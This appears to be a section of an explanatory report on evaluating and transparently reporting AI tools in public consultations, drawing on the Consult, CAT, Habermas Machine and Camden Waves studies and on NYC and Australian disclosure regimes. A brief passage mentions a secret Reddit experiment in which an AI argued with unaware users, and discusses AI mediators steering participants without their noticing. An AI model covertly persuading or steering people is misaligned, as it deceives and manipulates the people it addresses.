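Some of the "Other" labels were mistakes or marked a negative tone. When the reviewers looked again, they often felt that the response already fit the longer list of themes that Consult had produced and then condensed. They concluded that they should have trusted the AI's original themes more. This is a good reason for a transparency report to publish the long list alongside the final one and note who merged or dropped each theme.

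Even a perfect set of labels wouldn't guarantee a fair final document. The Scottish Government's published analysis gives exact numbers for the closed questions, but its account of people's reasoning sometimes combines the written responses with other correspondence and meetings, a step the F1 score doesn't measure.

### When reviewers start from the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) allows a rough comparison of tests with and without this problem. The department built CAT, a tool similar to Consult, with the Alan Turing Institute. The average F1 was 0.75 when people coded responses without seeing CAT's labels, and 0.93 when they edited CAT's labels, as the Scottish reviewers did with Consult's. The two tests used different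 questions, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap. Still, a report that gives an F1 score should state whether reviewers saw the tool's labels before coding.

The blind test also measured how well CAT found themes. CAT identified 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, a recall of 0.75. Another language model judged whether the themes matched, and it also made mistakes. In live use recall was 0.90, but the human reviewers started from CAT's list.

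Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a much larger test, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses to individual questions from a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 for agreement with a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 for agreement with each other. The Incubator, which built Consult, concludes that the tool's labels were more similar to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to each other. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports the same pattern for a review of the water industry, with scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between people.

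The design of the benefits test would by itself produce some of the AI's apparent advantage over people. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 responses and each independently changes 20 of Consult's labels. Each reviewer then agrees with Consult on 80 responses but with the other reviewer on only about 64, plus any they changed in the same way. Even careful reviewers who start from the same AI labels will usually agree less with each other than with the AI. The benefits figures also come from two different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between them.

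Scores can differ widely between phases. On responses from a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase and about 0.86 in the second. An operator that published only the first-phase scores would give a very different impression from one that published only the second-phase score.

Both evaluations also checked whether the AI made more mistakes with some people's responses. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. The similar scores are reassuring, but people answered only yes or no, so the evaluation couldn't compare wheelchair users with people who have asthma, for example. The Department for Transport found no systematic differences between the groups it could test. It had only 11 respondents aged 70 or over and 7 with no formal qualifications, so it couldn't test those groups. A council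 planning bus routes would particularly want to know about people aged 70 or over.

The department checked only the labelling for bias, but it acknowledges that bias is also a concern when the AI generates the themes. It cites a 2025 study by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, whose title states that using language models for qualitative analysis "can introduce serious bias".

The teams that built the tools also ran these evaluations, so none of them is an audit in the strict sense. They test how the AI sorts comments, and a tool that sorts well could still write a poor summary. Their scores also can't replace a check on a particular consultation, since CAT's F1 in the blind test ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question. The Department for Transport still suggests making the formal check of the labels optional and having staff review the themes instead. That is a sensible use of scarce time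 for most purposes, but a report that publishes counts of comments should include an error rate from the same consultation. To estimate that rate, the bus council could ask someone who hasn't seen the AI's tags to code 200 comments.

The AI's own confidence is no substitute for measuring its errors. When the department looked at the probabilities behind CAT's labels, they were all close to 100%, even for labels that reviewers thought were wrong. CAT does give confidence intervals for how common each theme is, but these show only how much the figure might vary with a different sample of responses and don't account for wrong labels.

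### Coverage and erasure

A summary can omit people even if every comment has the right tag. Zaghouani proposes scores to measure this, based on software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A similarity near 1 means two texts are very alike, and near 0 means they have little in common.

Coverage measures how well the summary represents each group of similar comments. For each group, the software finds the clause in the summary that comes closest to any of the group's comments. It then averages these best matches:

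Coverage = Σ (weight of the group × its best match) ÷ Σ (weights)

The operator can weight all groups equally or by size. Zaghouani also defines a diversity score, which is the same average taken over minority groups only. This score gives more weight to groups that are rare or distinctive, or that participants consider important.

Erasure measures how far the summary neglects important criticisms. For each comment that someone has flagged as an important criticism, the software takes the gap between a perfect match and the best match in the summary:

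Erasure = Σ (importance of the comment × (1 − its best match))

In Zaghouani's invented transport consultation of 200 people, the group of 12 who want better disabled access has a coverage score of 0.52. He gives no scores for the other four groups, but if each scored 0.90, weighting all five groups equally would give an average of (4 × 0.90 + 0.52) ÷ 5 = 0.82. Weighting them by size would give 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.52 = 0.88. Even if the draft had ignored the 12 people and their group had scored 0, the average weighted by size would still be 0.85. An operator who wants a good figure will weight by size, so the report should give each group's score as well as the average.

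The erasure score is a sum with no denominator, so a large consultation will tend to look worse than a small one. If one of the 12 comments has an importance of 0.85 and a best match of 0.52, it adds 0.85 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.41 to the score, and 12 such comments add 4.9. Dividing the score by the total importance of the flagged comments would fix this.

Zaghouani bases his warning level of 0.7 on the similarities that such software typically produces, and says it still needs calibrating against people's judgements of adequate representation. Until someone does that, a score of 0.52 is a reason to reread the draft, but a score of 0.71 doesn't show that the group is fairly represented. A group's score depends on its best-matching comment, so a group of twelve can score well even if the draft represents only one member well. Similarity can also be high between opposite statements, such as "The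 council should pay for wheelchair ramps" and "The council should not pay for wheelchair ramps", which differ by one word.

For the buses, a hand count is easier to defend. If residents raised nine themes that fewer than 30 people each mentioned, and the summary includes five, the report can list all nine, with the number of residents behind each and the reason for leaving out the other four. Zaghouani recommends that people, rather than language models, judge whether a summary is fair, partly because one study found that models consistently overrate AI-written answers.

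### What the Habermas Machine experiments measured

Another way to test a summary is to ask the people whose views it is meant to represent. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with an AI system called the Habermas Machine, in experiments involving 5,734 people in the UK. They published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

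Participants worked in groups of up to five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The AI wrote revised versions, the group ranked them, and everyone chose between the original winner and the revised winner. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

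Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Zaghouani puts the share who preferred the AI at just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The result is solid but modest, and it measures the approval that the researchers had trained the system to win.

They also tested how much weight minorities received by comparing the text of each statement with the opinions of the majority and the minority. In the first round, the statements reflected each side roughly in proportion to its size. The statements revised after the criticisms gave minorities more than their proportional share. This is good evidence that an AI mediator doesn't simply side with the majority, at least in groups of five.

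The meaning of proportional weight is less clear in a large consultation. In a group of five, a lone dissenter is 20% and can expect a sentence or two. In Zaghouani's example, the 12 people are 6% of the total, so their proportional share of an 800-word summary is 48 words, which may be enough to ask for wheelchair-accessible vehicles but not to explain why they are needed.

Critics object that approval doesn't make a statement legitimate. Zaghouani summarises several of them. Alessandro Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus. Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, praises the findings but argues that AI should strengthen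 the human relationships in a deliberation.

Part of this objection applies to any consultation, because people can approve of a statement for poor reasons, such as that it is too vague to offend anyone. The experiments had a more specific problem because participants never dealt with one another directly. Someone who endorsed a statement could judge whether it was fair to her but was badly placed to judge whether it was fair to the other four. An approval rate of 80% in the bus consultation would have the same weakness, and the other 20% might include every wheelchair user. Approval still matters, since it would be hard to defend a summary that the participants rejected. The report should give the approval rate for each group with a distinct view as well as the overall rate.

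Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that designing a system to be fair doesn't guarantee fair results. They discuss what could go wrong at each step:

| Step | Possible unfairness | What a report could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the candidate statements | No candidate reflects a minority's view; the original system only prevented exact duplicates | All the candidates, not only the winner |
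| Predicting how each person would rank them | The model misreads some people more than others, for example those who write non-standard English | How often the predictions matched people's real rankings, by group |
| Combining the rankings | The voting rule favours the majority, or deliberately favours minorities | The rule, and who chose it |

The suggestions in the last column do not come from Tessler and colleagues, although they propose showing participants the predictions so that participants can correct them. The middle row seems the most useful, because participants rank real statements anyway and the operator can compare those rankings with the predictions with almost no extra work. Tessler and colleagues also say that their measure of minority influence is imperfect, since good common-ground statements often use ideas and wording that nobody submitted.

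They warn that the method might produce short, bland statements if applied to a very large group. As an alternative, they imagine 1,000 residents, the same number as in the bus consultation, at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level.

This would be easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 comments, but it could underrepresent views held by people who are spread across many tables. If the 60 residents who raise wheelchair access sit at 60 different tables, each is one of ten people at the table, and the topic may drop out of most statements in the first round. If they sit together at six tables, six statements will be mostly about it. Because the same 60 comments could lead to different results depending on the seating, the council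 would have to publish how it formed the groups and count how many tables' statements mentioned wheelchair access at each level.

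## Collecting and reporting participant feedback

If resident 368 stops writing after 12 May, the log doesn't show why. She may have run out of things to say about buses, or she may have decided that the council didn't want to hear about the crossing. The council can only find out by asking her. It can also ask residents whether they felt heard, whether they recognise their views in the summary, whether they understood what the AI was doing, and whether anything pushed them towards a view they don't hold.

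### What to ask and when

These questions would suit the bus consultation:

| What the council wants to learn | Question | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Did residents feel heard? | "I was able to say what I wanted to say." | After each session |
| Do they expect to have influence? | "What residents said will affect the new routes." | Before the discussion, at the end, and after the decision |
| Do they recognise their views? | "The draft summary includes the point that matters most to me. If not, what is missing?" | While the council can still change the draft |
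| Do they understand the AI's role? | "Which of these did the AI do: prompt people, hide messages, write the summary, choose the routes?" | At the end |
| Did they feel pushed? | "Did anyone or anything push you towards a view you don't hold? What happened?" | After each session |
| Do they accept the process? | "The process was fair, whatever I think of the result." | After the decision |

Surveys should ask participants separately whether they feel heard and whether they think their input has influence, because the answers can differ. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a test of VoicesView, an AI tool that finds what people have said at council meetings and summarises it with links to the original comments. After 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used it, the share who agreed that local government hears their own voice rose from 28% to 46%,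 but they did not become more likely to believe that public comment influences council decisions. An operator who asked only one of these questions could report a success or a failure depending on which one it chose.

The question about the AI's role has a right answer, which makes it more useful than asking people whether they understood. If a third of residents wrongly tick "choose the routes", the council explained the AI badly, even if those residents feel well informed.

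The question about fairness matters most for people who lose their bus stop. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), which tested AI interviews and a visualisation with 181 paid online workers, builds on earlier research into why people accept decisions they dislike. That research suggests a fair process matters more than getting one's way. The council should publish the answers of residents who lose a stop separately, since those who gain a bus have an easy reason to call the process fair.

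Asking participants the same questions more than once shows when their opinions changed. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents represented people in policy discussions, and participants answered questions before each process, after each cycle of discussion and at the end. A council that also reuses wording from earlier surveys can compare its results with theirs. On Stanford's platform, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "opposing arguments were considered". Tessler and colleagues report that groups with an AI mediator rated their discussions as highly as groups with a human one on several such questions.

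### How non-response changes the headline

Suppose the council sends its final survey to all 1,000 participating residents, and 400 answer, of whom 320 are satisfied. The council can truthfully announce that 80% of respondents were satisfied, but it doesn't know whether the other 600 were. The figure for all participants could be anywhere from 320 ÷ 1,000 = 32%, if none of the 600 were satisfied, to (320 + 600) ÷ 1,000 = 92%, if all of them were. In general, if a share *r* of participants answers and a share *s* of those is satisfied, the share of all participants who are satisfied lies between *r* × *s* and *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*).

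Neither extreme is likely, but the usual margin of error makes the result look more certain than it is. For 400 answers it is about 4 points either way, which suggests a range of 76% to 84%. That calculation assumes the respondents were picked at random, but they chose whether to answer. Weighting the answers by age can correct for a shortage of young respondents, but angry participants may still be underrepresented.

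The council could instead telephone 100 of the 600, chosen at random. If 70 answer and 35 of those are satisfied, then between 35 and 65 of the 100 are satisfied. If the same holds for all 600, satisfaction across the whole consultation is between 53% and 71%, plus or minus some sampling error. This range is still wide, but it no longer includes 80%.

People who dropped out are the hardest to reach and may well have the most to complain about. A survey on the last screen misses all of them, so the council should write to everyone who joined, including those who left after one message. The report should also give separate results for the 20 residents whose messages the AI hid. They are only 2% of participants, so even if all of them were dissatisfied, the overall satisfaction figure would fall by two points at most. Because the group is so small, the report should give counts, such as "11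 of the 20 answered, and 4 thought the decision was fair".

### The Waves trial in Camden

Camden Council in London asked residents about adult social care between September 2025 and March 2026. The consultation was the first trial of Waves, a model led by the think tank Demos that alternates between open online surveys and a small panel of residents. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) gives enough numbers for readers to work out the effect of non-response. In the third phase, 1,123 people started the survey, 564 finished it, and 542 answered the evaluation questions at the end. Of those 542, 78% gave the software four or five stars.

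| Who counts as a participant | Lowest possible share giving 4 or 5 stars | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| The 542 who answered the evaluation | 78% | 78% |
| The 564 who finished | 75% | 79% |
| The 1,123 who started | 38% | 89% |

Some of the 1,123 people probably opened the page, looked at it and left, so 38% is too harsh a measure. But the 1,123 also include anyone who gave up because the software annoyed them.

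The council describes the 78% as a slight improvement on the first phase, when 71% of 896 people gave four or five stars. It had cut the opening questions, which may have made the survey more pleasant to use. But 26% of third-phase participants had also taken part in the first phase, and people who disliked the software then had less reason to come back, so the higher rating may partly reflect who returned. The ratings also measure whether people liked using the software, not whether it represented them fairly.

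The panel also lost people. The council invited 50 residents, 41 took part, and 30 returned for the final phase. Afterwards, 93% of respondents thought the outcomes fairly reflected the discussion, and 100% felt that they could share their opinions and that the process took account of them. The council doesn't state how many of the 30 answered. Even if all of them did, the 100% figures could fall to 73% of the 41 who took part, because the 11 who didn't return may have disagreed.

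The council attributes the dropouts mostly to changes in people's lives. That may be true, but the 11 people who left are the ones who could confirm it. The share of Asian or Asian British members fell from 17% to 13%, and the share of Black members fell from 12% to 10%. These drops amount to roughly three people and two people. That is far too few to show whether the process was driving anyone away, but it is a good reason to call those five and ask why they left.

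The panel also answered before anyone could know what influence it would have. It finished in March 2026, and in July Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) asked the cabinet to note the panel's conclusions as a foundation for future strategy. Asking the same 30 people again once that strategy exists would better test whether the council took account of their views.

Camden acted on some of the feedback. Participants found PSi, an audio discussion tool, less user-friendly than Zoom, so the council used only Zoom for the final phase. It still prefers in-person or hybrid formats to fully digital ones. A transparency report should list changes made in response to feedback, because residents are more likely to fill in the next survey if they see that their last answers had some effect.

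### The people who never joined

Even if every participant responds, the feedback leaves out people who stayed away because of the AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested whether mentioning AI puts people off. They recruited 1,850 German adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans, and asked after each one how interested the person would be in taking part.

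Interest averaged 3.95 overall and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task. Expected quality, measured by five questions on topics such as fairness and trust, was 0.29 points lower. These effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation, but they varied with people's views of AI. People who saw large benefits in AI were about as willing to join an AI-run deliberation as a human-run one, while people worried about its risks were noticeably less willing. Respondents were especially wary of AI summarising and combining opinions, which is what most operators want it for, but didn't mind it checking facts.

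Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, this is good evidence that mentioning AI lowered stated interest among German adults in February 2025. It can't show how many people would stay away from a real consultation, since nobody in the experiment had to attend one.

AI sceptics may decline the bus council's invitation, leaving a group of residents who report that they like the AI moderator. Experience may also soften people's views. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* describes an experiment in which people rated identical messages lower for warmth and competence when the label named an AI facilitator instead of a human one. Those who had been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it. Participants could therefore be highly satisfied even if there is a good deal of suspicion in the rest of the town. In the invitation, the council could ask people who decline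 to give a reason, with "I don't want an AI to moderate or summarise what I say" among the options.

### A public panel on Consult

An operator can also seek feedback from members of the public who took no part in the process. The innovation charity Nesta did this for Consult, the British government's tool. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), 144 adults attended 18 workshops in May and June 2025. In sessions of about three and a half hours, participants met in small groups to watch videos about the tool and discuss its benefits and risks, and they voted individually.

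By the end, 67% agreed that Consult would benefit the consultation process and 10% disagreed. Fewer (45%) agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 29% disagreed. More than 75% were still concerned about someone manipulating the model after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it.

With a random sample of 144, the 67% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because an agency recruited the participants, and those in the same workshop influenced one another. A quarter of the participants lived in the North East of England, probably because Nesta held some of the workshops in Newcastle. The panel is evidence that people who have had the tool explained to them are mostly comfortable with it, on certain conditions. It doesn't show whether people who answered a real consultation recognised their views in the results, because the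 participants were judging a description of the tool.

The videos drew partly on information from the developer, the Incubator for AI, which also reviewed the scripts for accuracy and balance alongside Nesta's staff and an AI expert. The developer is well placed to spot factual errors, but it also has an interest in how the risks are presented. Publishing the scripts would let readers judge their balance.

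Nesta's headlines also show why a report needs to include the exact wording of its questions. One headline is that 85% of people thought human oversight was a necessary safeguard, but the question asked them to choose up to three of six safeguards that mattered most to them. One participant objected that they "wouldn't want anyone to think the others are not important". Someone who left out "Be transparent" may have wanted it very much but already chosen three others. Another headline is an "11% increase" in trust that the public sector will use AI responsibly. The share of people with that trust rose from 34% to 45%, which is an increase of 11 percentage points, or about a third.

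### Who collects the answers, and what happens to complaints

Residents may hesitate to criticise a council that also handles their housing or their children's school places. It would be better for a university or another outside body to send out the survey, keep the names, and give the council only the totals. The council can tell this body which 20 residents had a message hidden, so that their answers can be counted separately, but the council should never receive individual answers. It also shouldn't publish results for each group of ten, because people could easily guess who the one dissatisfied person in group 37 was.

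In the largest survey of this kind, the people who built the AI also analysed the feedback on it. For its 2026 edition, the AAAI conference, a major meeting of AI researchers, added a clearly labelled AI review to the two or more human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI reviews gave no scores. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Ethics boards at three universities reviewed the study design, which helps check how researchers treat participants but not how they interpret the answers.

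The survey drew 5,834 responses, but each response covers one review, so the same person could submit several. Only 2,009 of them were about AI reviews. Even if each of those concerned a different paper, more than 90% of the AI reviews received no feedback. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to answer. The sample can show what kinds of strengths and weaknesses people noticed, but not that most of the conference's authors and reviewers found the AI useful.

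The more specific questions were more informative. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% reported that the review changed their evaluation of the paper. An operator who published only the answers about usefulness would omit this last result.

The comparison also depends on who answered which questionnaire. Authors filled in about 65% of the questionnaires on human reviews but only 29% of those on AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, the overall comparison will favor the AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues therefore also compare the two kinds of review within each role, and they publish a table of which questions each role received. The bus council should follow their example and print every question, the number of answers to each, and the full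 spread from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

Free-text complaints need more care than tick-box answers. Biswas and colleagues had 320 usable comments, which GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sorted into 33 themes. The researchers decided that 9 themes were general opinions about AI in peer review, not about this pilot, and left them out of their ranking of the most common complaints. They mention elsewhere that many respondents objected on principle, arguing that AI undermines the trust and human effort that peer review depends on. But a reader who looked only at the ranking would think the main problems were weak judgement of a paper's importance and too much nitpicking.

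A council could easily do the same by filing "I don't want a machine reading my comments" under general opinions. That complaint belongs in the ranking, because the council chose to use the machine. OpenAI also supplied the model that wrote the reviews and sponsored the pilot with free computing credits. Its newer model may have sorted the complaints fairly, but an operator can avoid the suspicion by having a person read them. Reading 400 short comments would take a day or two. The report should then state how many people made each complaint and how the council replied.

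### The power to contest the text

A survey lets a resident tell the council that the summary is wrong, but the council can thank her and leave it unchanged. A challenge procedure obliges someone to answer her while the text is still open. The procedure that Zaghouani proposes, which is still untested, works like this:

1. Each participant can make up to three challenges per round, a limit meant to stop anyone flooding the system.
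2. People from underrepresented groups get a higher limit, for example 3 + 2 × (1 − the group's share of participants).
3. If a participant asks for another wording, the AI offers two or three alternatives that keep the links to the original contributions.
4. A human facilitator takes over any dispute that the four-hour review doesn't settle.
5. If enough participants object to an output, for example 20% of those who are active, the operator has to reconsider it.

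In Zaghouani's transport example, 12 of 200 people want better disabled access, and each of them would get 3 + 2 × 0.94 = 4.88 challenges, presumably rounded to five. One of them contests the phrase "inclusive design", picks a new wording, and sees the summary change without a facilitator stepping in.

That is quick, but one person has picked a sentence to represent 200. Zaghouani partly deals with this through ratification. A random selection of participants reviews the text, the operator revises it, and then everyone votes, with a minimum turnout. The council should also show the changed clause to the residents whose comments it draws on, since the new wording might misrepresent them instead.

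The 20% threshold is a bigger problem for minorities. It requires 40 of the 200 people, so the 12 would need 28 more to force a reconsideration. In the bus consultation, the 60 residents who raised wheelchair access would need 140 more if all 1,000 count as active, but only 20 more if 400 do. The council therefore has to define "active" before it knows who will object. It could also set a separate threshold for people directly affected by a clause, such as half of the people whose comments the AI drew on.

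Zaghouani suggests recording how often people challenge, how many challenges the operator resolves, how long this takes, and whether some groups use the procedure more than others. He also recommends an exit survey on whether the operator really dealt with people's challenges. With invented results, the bus report might contain:

| Figure | Result | What the committee might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 40, from 31 residents | Did the other 969 know they could challenge the text? |
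| Outcome | 22 changes, 14 refusals, 4 unanswered | Why did the council refuse 14? |
| Time to answer | 30 within four hours, 6 later, 4 never | Who was on duty for the late ones? |
| Use by different groups | 1 challenger among the 60 who raised wheelchair access | Does the challenge page work with a screen reader? |
| Exit survey | 12 of the 20 challengers who replied were satisfied with the answer | What did the other 8 want? |

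From these results, the council could report a 90% resolution rate if it counts refusals as resolved, or 55% if it counts only changes. It should publish both figures. A low number of challenges is also ambiguous, because residents may have liked the summary or never found the button.

### Satisfied participants who were misrepresented

Participants can be happy with a process that served them badly. During the second phase of Waves, the Camden panel held some of its discussions without a human facilitator. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that 83–93% of participants, depending on the session, felt they had opportunities to share their ideas. Yet Demos staff who listened in heard many silences, and one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word".

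Camden Council later concluded that the panel's ranking of 71 possible actions lacked rigour. PSi had shown each participant only some of the ideas, allowed ten minutes per discussion, and quickly eliminated the ideas with the fewest votes. Participants could truthfully report that they had been able to speak, but they could not judge how well the panel had considered ideas they were never shown.

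Steering is even harder for participants to report. Tessler and colleagues note that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. That is reassuring about crude pressure, but people don't usually notice when they have been swayed by a well-chosen argument or by the absence of one. In a secret experiment on Reddit, users didn't even know that an AI was arguing with them. Stanford's platform skips some prompts at random, which allows a better test of steering.

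Satisfaction figures are useful alongside the measures of representation if the council breaks both down by the same groups. Suppose 24 of the 60 residents who raised wheelchair access answer the survey. Twenty are satisfied with the process, but only 9 find their main point in the summary, which contains a single clause about "inclusive design". The committee should pay more attention to the 9 than to the 20, because many residents were satisfied with the process even though they did not find their main point in the summary.

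The two kinds of evidence can also conflict in the other direction. If the software gives a group a coverage score of 0.90 but most of its members don't recognise their views, someone should read the clause, because it may reverse their position, for example by saying that the council should *not* pay for ramps.

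## What self-reporting leaves out and how outsiders can check

Everything the transport committee knows about the bus consultation, from the 20 hidden messages to the survey results, comes from the council. Without telling an outright lie, the council could have published nothing, defined "intervention" so narrowly that most of the 400 went uncounted, filled its report with claims that nobody can disprove, or blamed its mistakes on a settings error. Similar problems have turned up among employers, government agencies and AI companies, and those cases show what outsiders need to detect them.

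### Employers that publish nothing

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

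That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) gives the results, which the researchers verified and supplemented by writing to the employers.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
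| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study can't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because they can count only the employers that complied. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% figure may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

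When a council has published no transparency report, residents can't tell whether it used no AI or used AI without disclosing it. The council can remove much of this doubt by listing every consultation it runs, with an entry for AI use even if the entry is "none". Unlike a blank, "none" is a claim that an employee or a software invoice can show to be false.

Such a list still depends on whoever fills it in. New York City's government relies on its agencies to self-report the AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting better, using more AI, or both.

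Inspectors who start from what employers publish will miss those that publish nothing, and even the department that enforces Local Law 144 had this problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The department struggled most when employers hadn't disclosed their AI or posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's own summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

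### Deciding what counts

The 23 employers that said the law didn't apply to them may well have been right. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore rent identical software and only one would have to publish anything. Which one depends on how each describes its hiring process, and nobody outside the company can formally challenge that description.

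The bus council could shrink its own figures in the same way. If it classifies everything except a hidden message as a "system notification", the number of reported interventions falls from 400 to 20, and the average from 4 per group to 0.2, even though the consultation hasn't changed. The committee can easily spot this if the council published its definitions before the discussions began, but will probably miss it otherwise.

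Operators can also choose which results to publish. The New York audits report impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8.

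The software may be that fair, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search, and it didn't reply to the researchers. Employers have a motive to withhold a bad result, because someone could use it to sue them. *Null Compliance* treats this as consistent with selective publication but not as proof, which seems right because proof would have to come from the unposted audits.

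Employers also omitted 20% of the ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data. The city's rules allow this, and ratios for very small groups are unreliable. However, most of the missing ratios were for indigenous people, so readers learn least about some of the applicants with the most reason to worry. If the bus council leaves out a group of 12 for the same reason, it should still state the group's size and explain the omission.

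Readers can compare two published figures, as researchers did with the social media platforms' reports, only if the operator hasn't taken either off its website. New York has no central collection of audits, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, described extensive difficulties in gathering the 116 they could find up to early November 2024. A council could avoid these problems at little expense by depositing each report, and each later correction, with a library or public archive that it doesn't control.

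### Statements that tell readers nothing

Some operators publish on time and still disclose very little. Since February 2025 most Australian national government agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, collected 110 statements and read them all. Some were good. One agency described a specific use of AI in detail, and another gave the name, phone number and email address of the official responsible. Many had gaps:

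| Problem | Statements (of 110) |
|---|---|
| Repeats or paraphrases the official standard without giving substance | 19 |
| Does not address human oversight | 14 |
| Does not record that the agency has appointed a responsible official | 11 |
| Leaves it unclear whether the agency uses AI now | 5 |

Some of these gaps are harmless because 14 of the agencies don't use AI. But 7 of the 14 statements that omitted human oversight came from agencies that use AI.

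The 19 paraphrases are the most instructive. The official standard tells agencies to disclose uses where the public may interact directly with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. The Treasury stated, in nearly the same words, that it has no such uses. Weatherall and colleagues point out that this could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people but not significantly, or that it affects them significantly but a human is involved. The Treasury has complied with the standard, but readers still don't know which is true.

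Weatherall and colleagues call this "literal compliance" and blame the standard more than the agencies. They recommend asking separately whether the AI interacts with the public, whether it significantly affects people, and whether it makes any decisions without a human.

Readers can detect such a sentence by asking what would make it false. Suppose the bus council writes that "the AI did not significantly affect any contribution without human oversight". Resident 368's warning about the crossing disappeared for two hours before a member of staff looked at it, but the council could still defend the sentence by calling two hours insignificant or by pointing out that Moderator B eventually restored the message. By contrast, the sentence "The AI hid 20 messages before any member of staff had read them" would be false if the number were 21.

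Difficult language makes empty statements harder to recognise. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, found that the typical statement is only about 500 words long but needs a college-level reader, much like a privacy policy nearly ten times its length. Only 41% of the statements define AI. Pan and colleagues also had the language model GPT-5 mark the statements for plain language, and none of the 101 earned the point for using simple words. That result looks too harsh, because the model penalised words such as "assess" and "prepare", and a person checked only ten of its markings.

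The two studies also give different counts of the agencies that failed to publish, mainly because there was no public list of the agencies required to do so.

| Who counted | Statements found | Agencies without one |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy | 92 | 0 |
| Weatherall and colleagues | 110, some of them voluntary | 30 that may have had a duty |
| Pan and colleagues | 101 | 72 |

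The Digital Transformation Agency counted 100% compliance, while Pan and colleagues counted 101 of 173 agencies, or 58%. The difference comes mostly from which agencies each considered bound by the policy, so neither figure is very informative without its list of agencies. The official list of 92 also includes a health agency that closed in 2014, for which Weatherall and colleagues could find neither a statement nor a website. Anyone with the list could have found this mistake online in minutes, but Weatherall and colleagues discovered it only because the Digital Transformation Agency shared its list with them.

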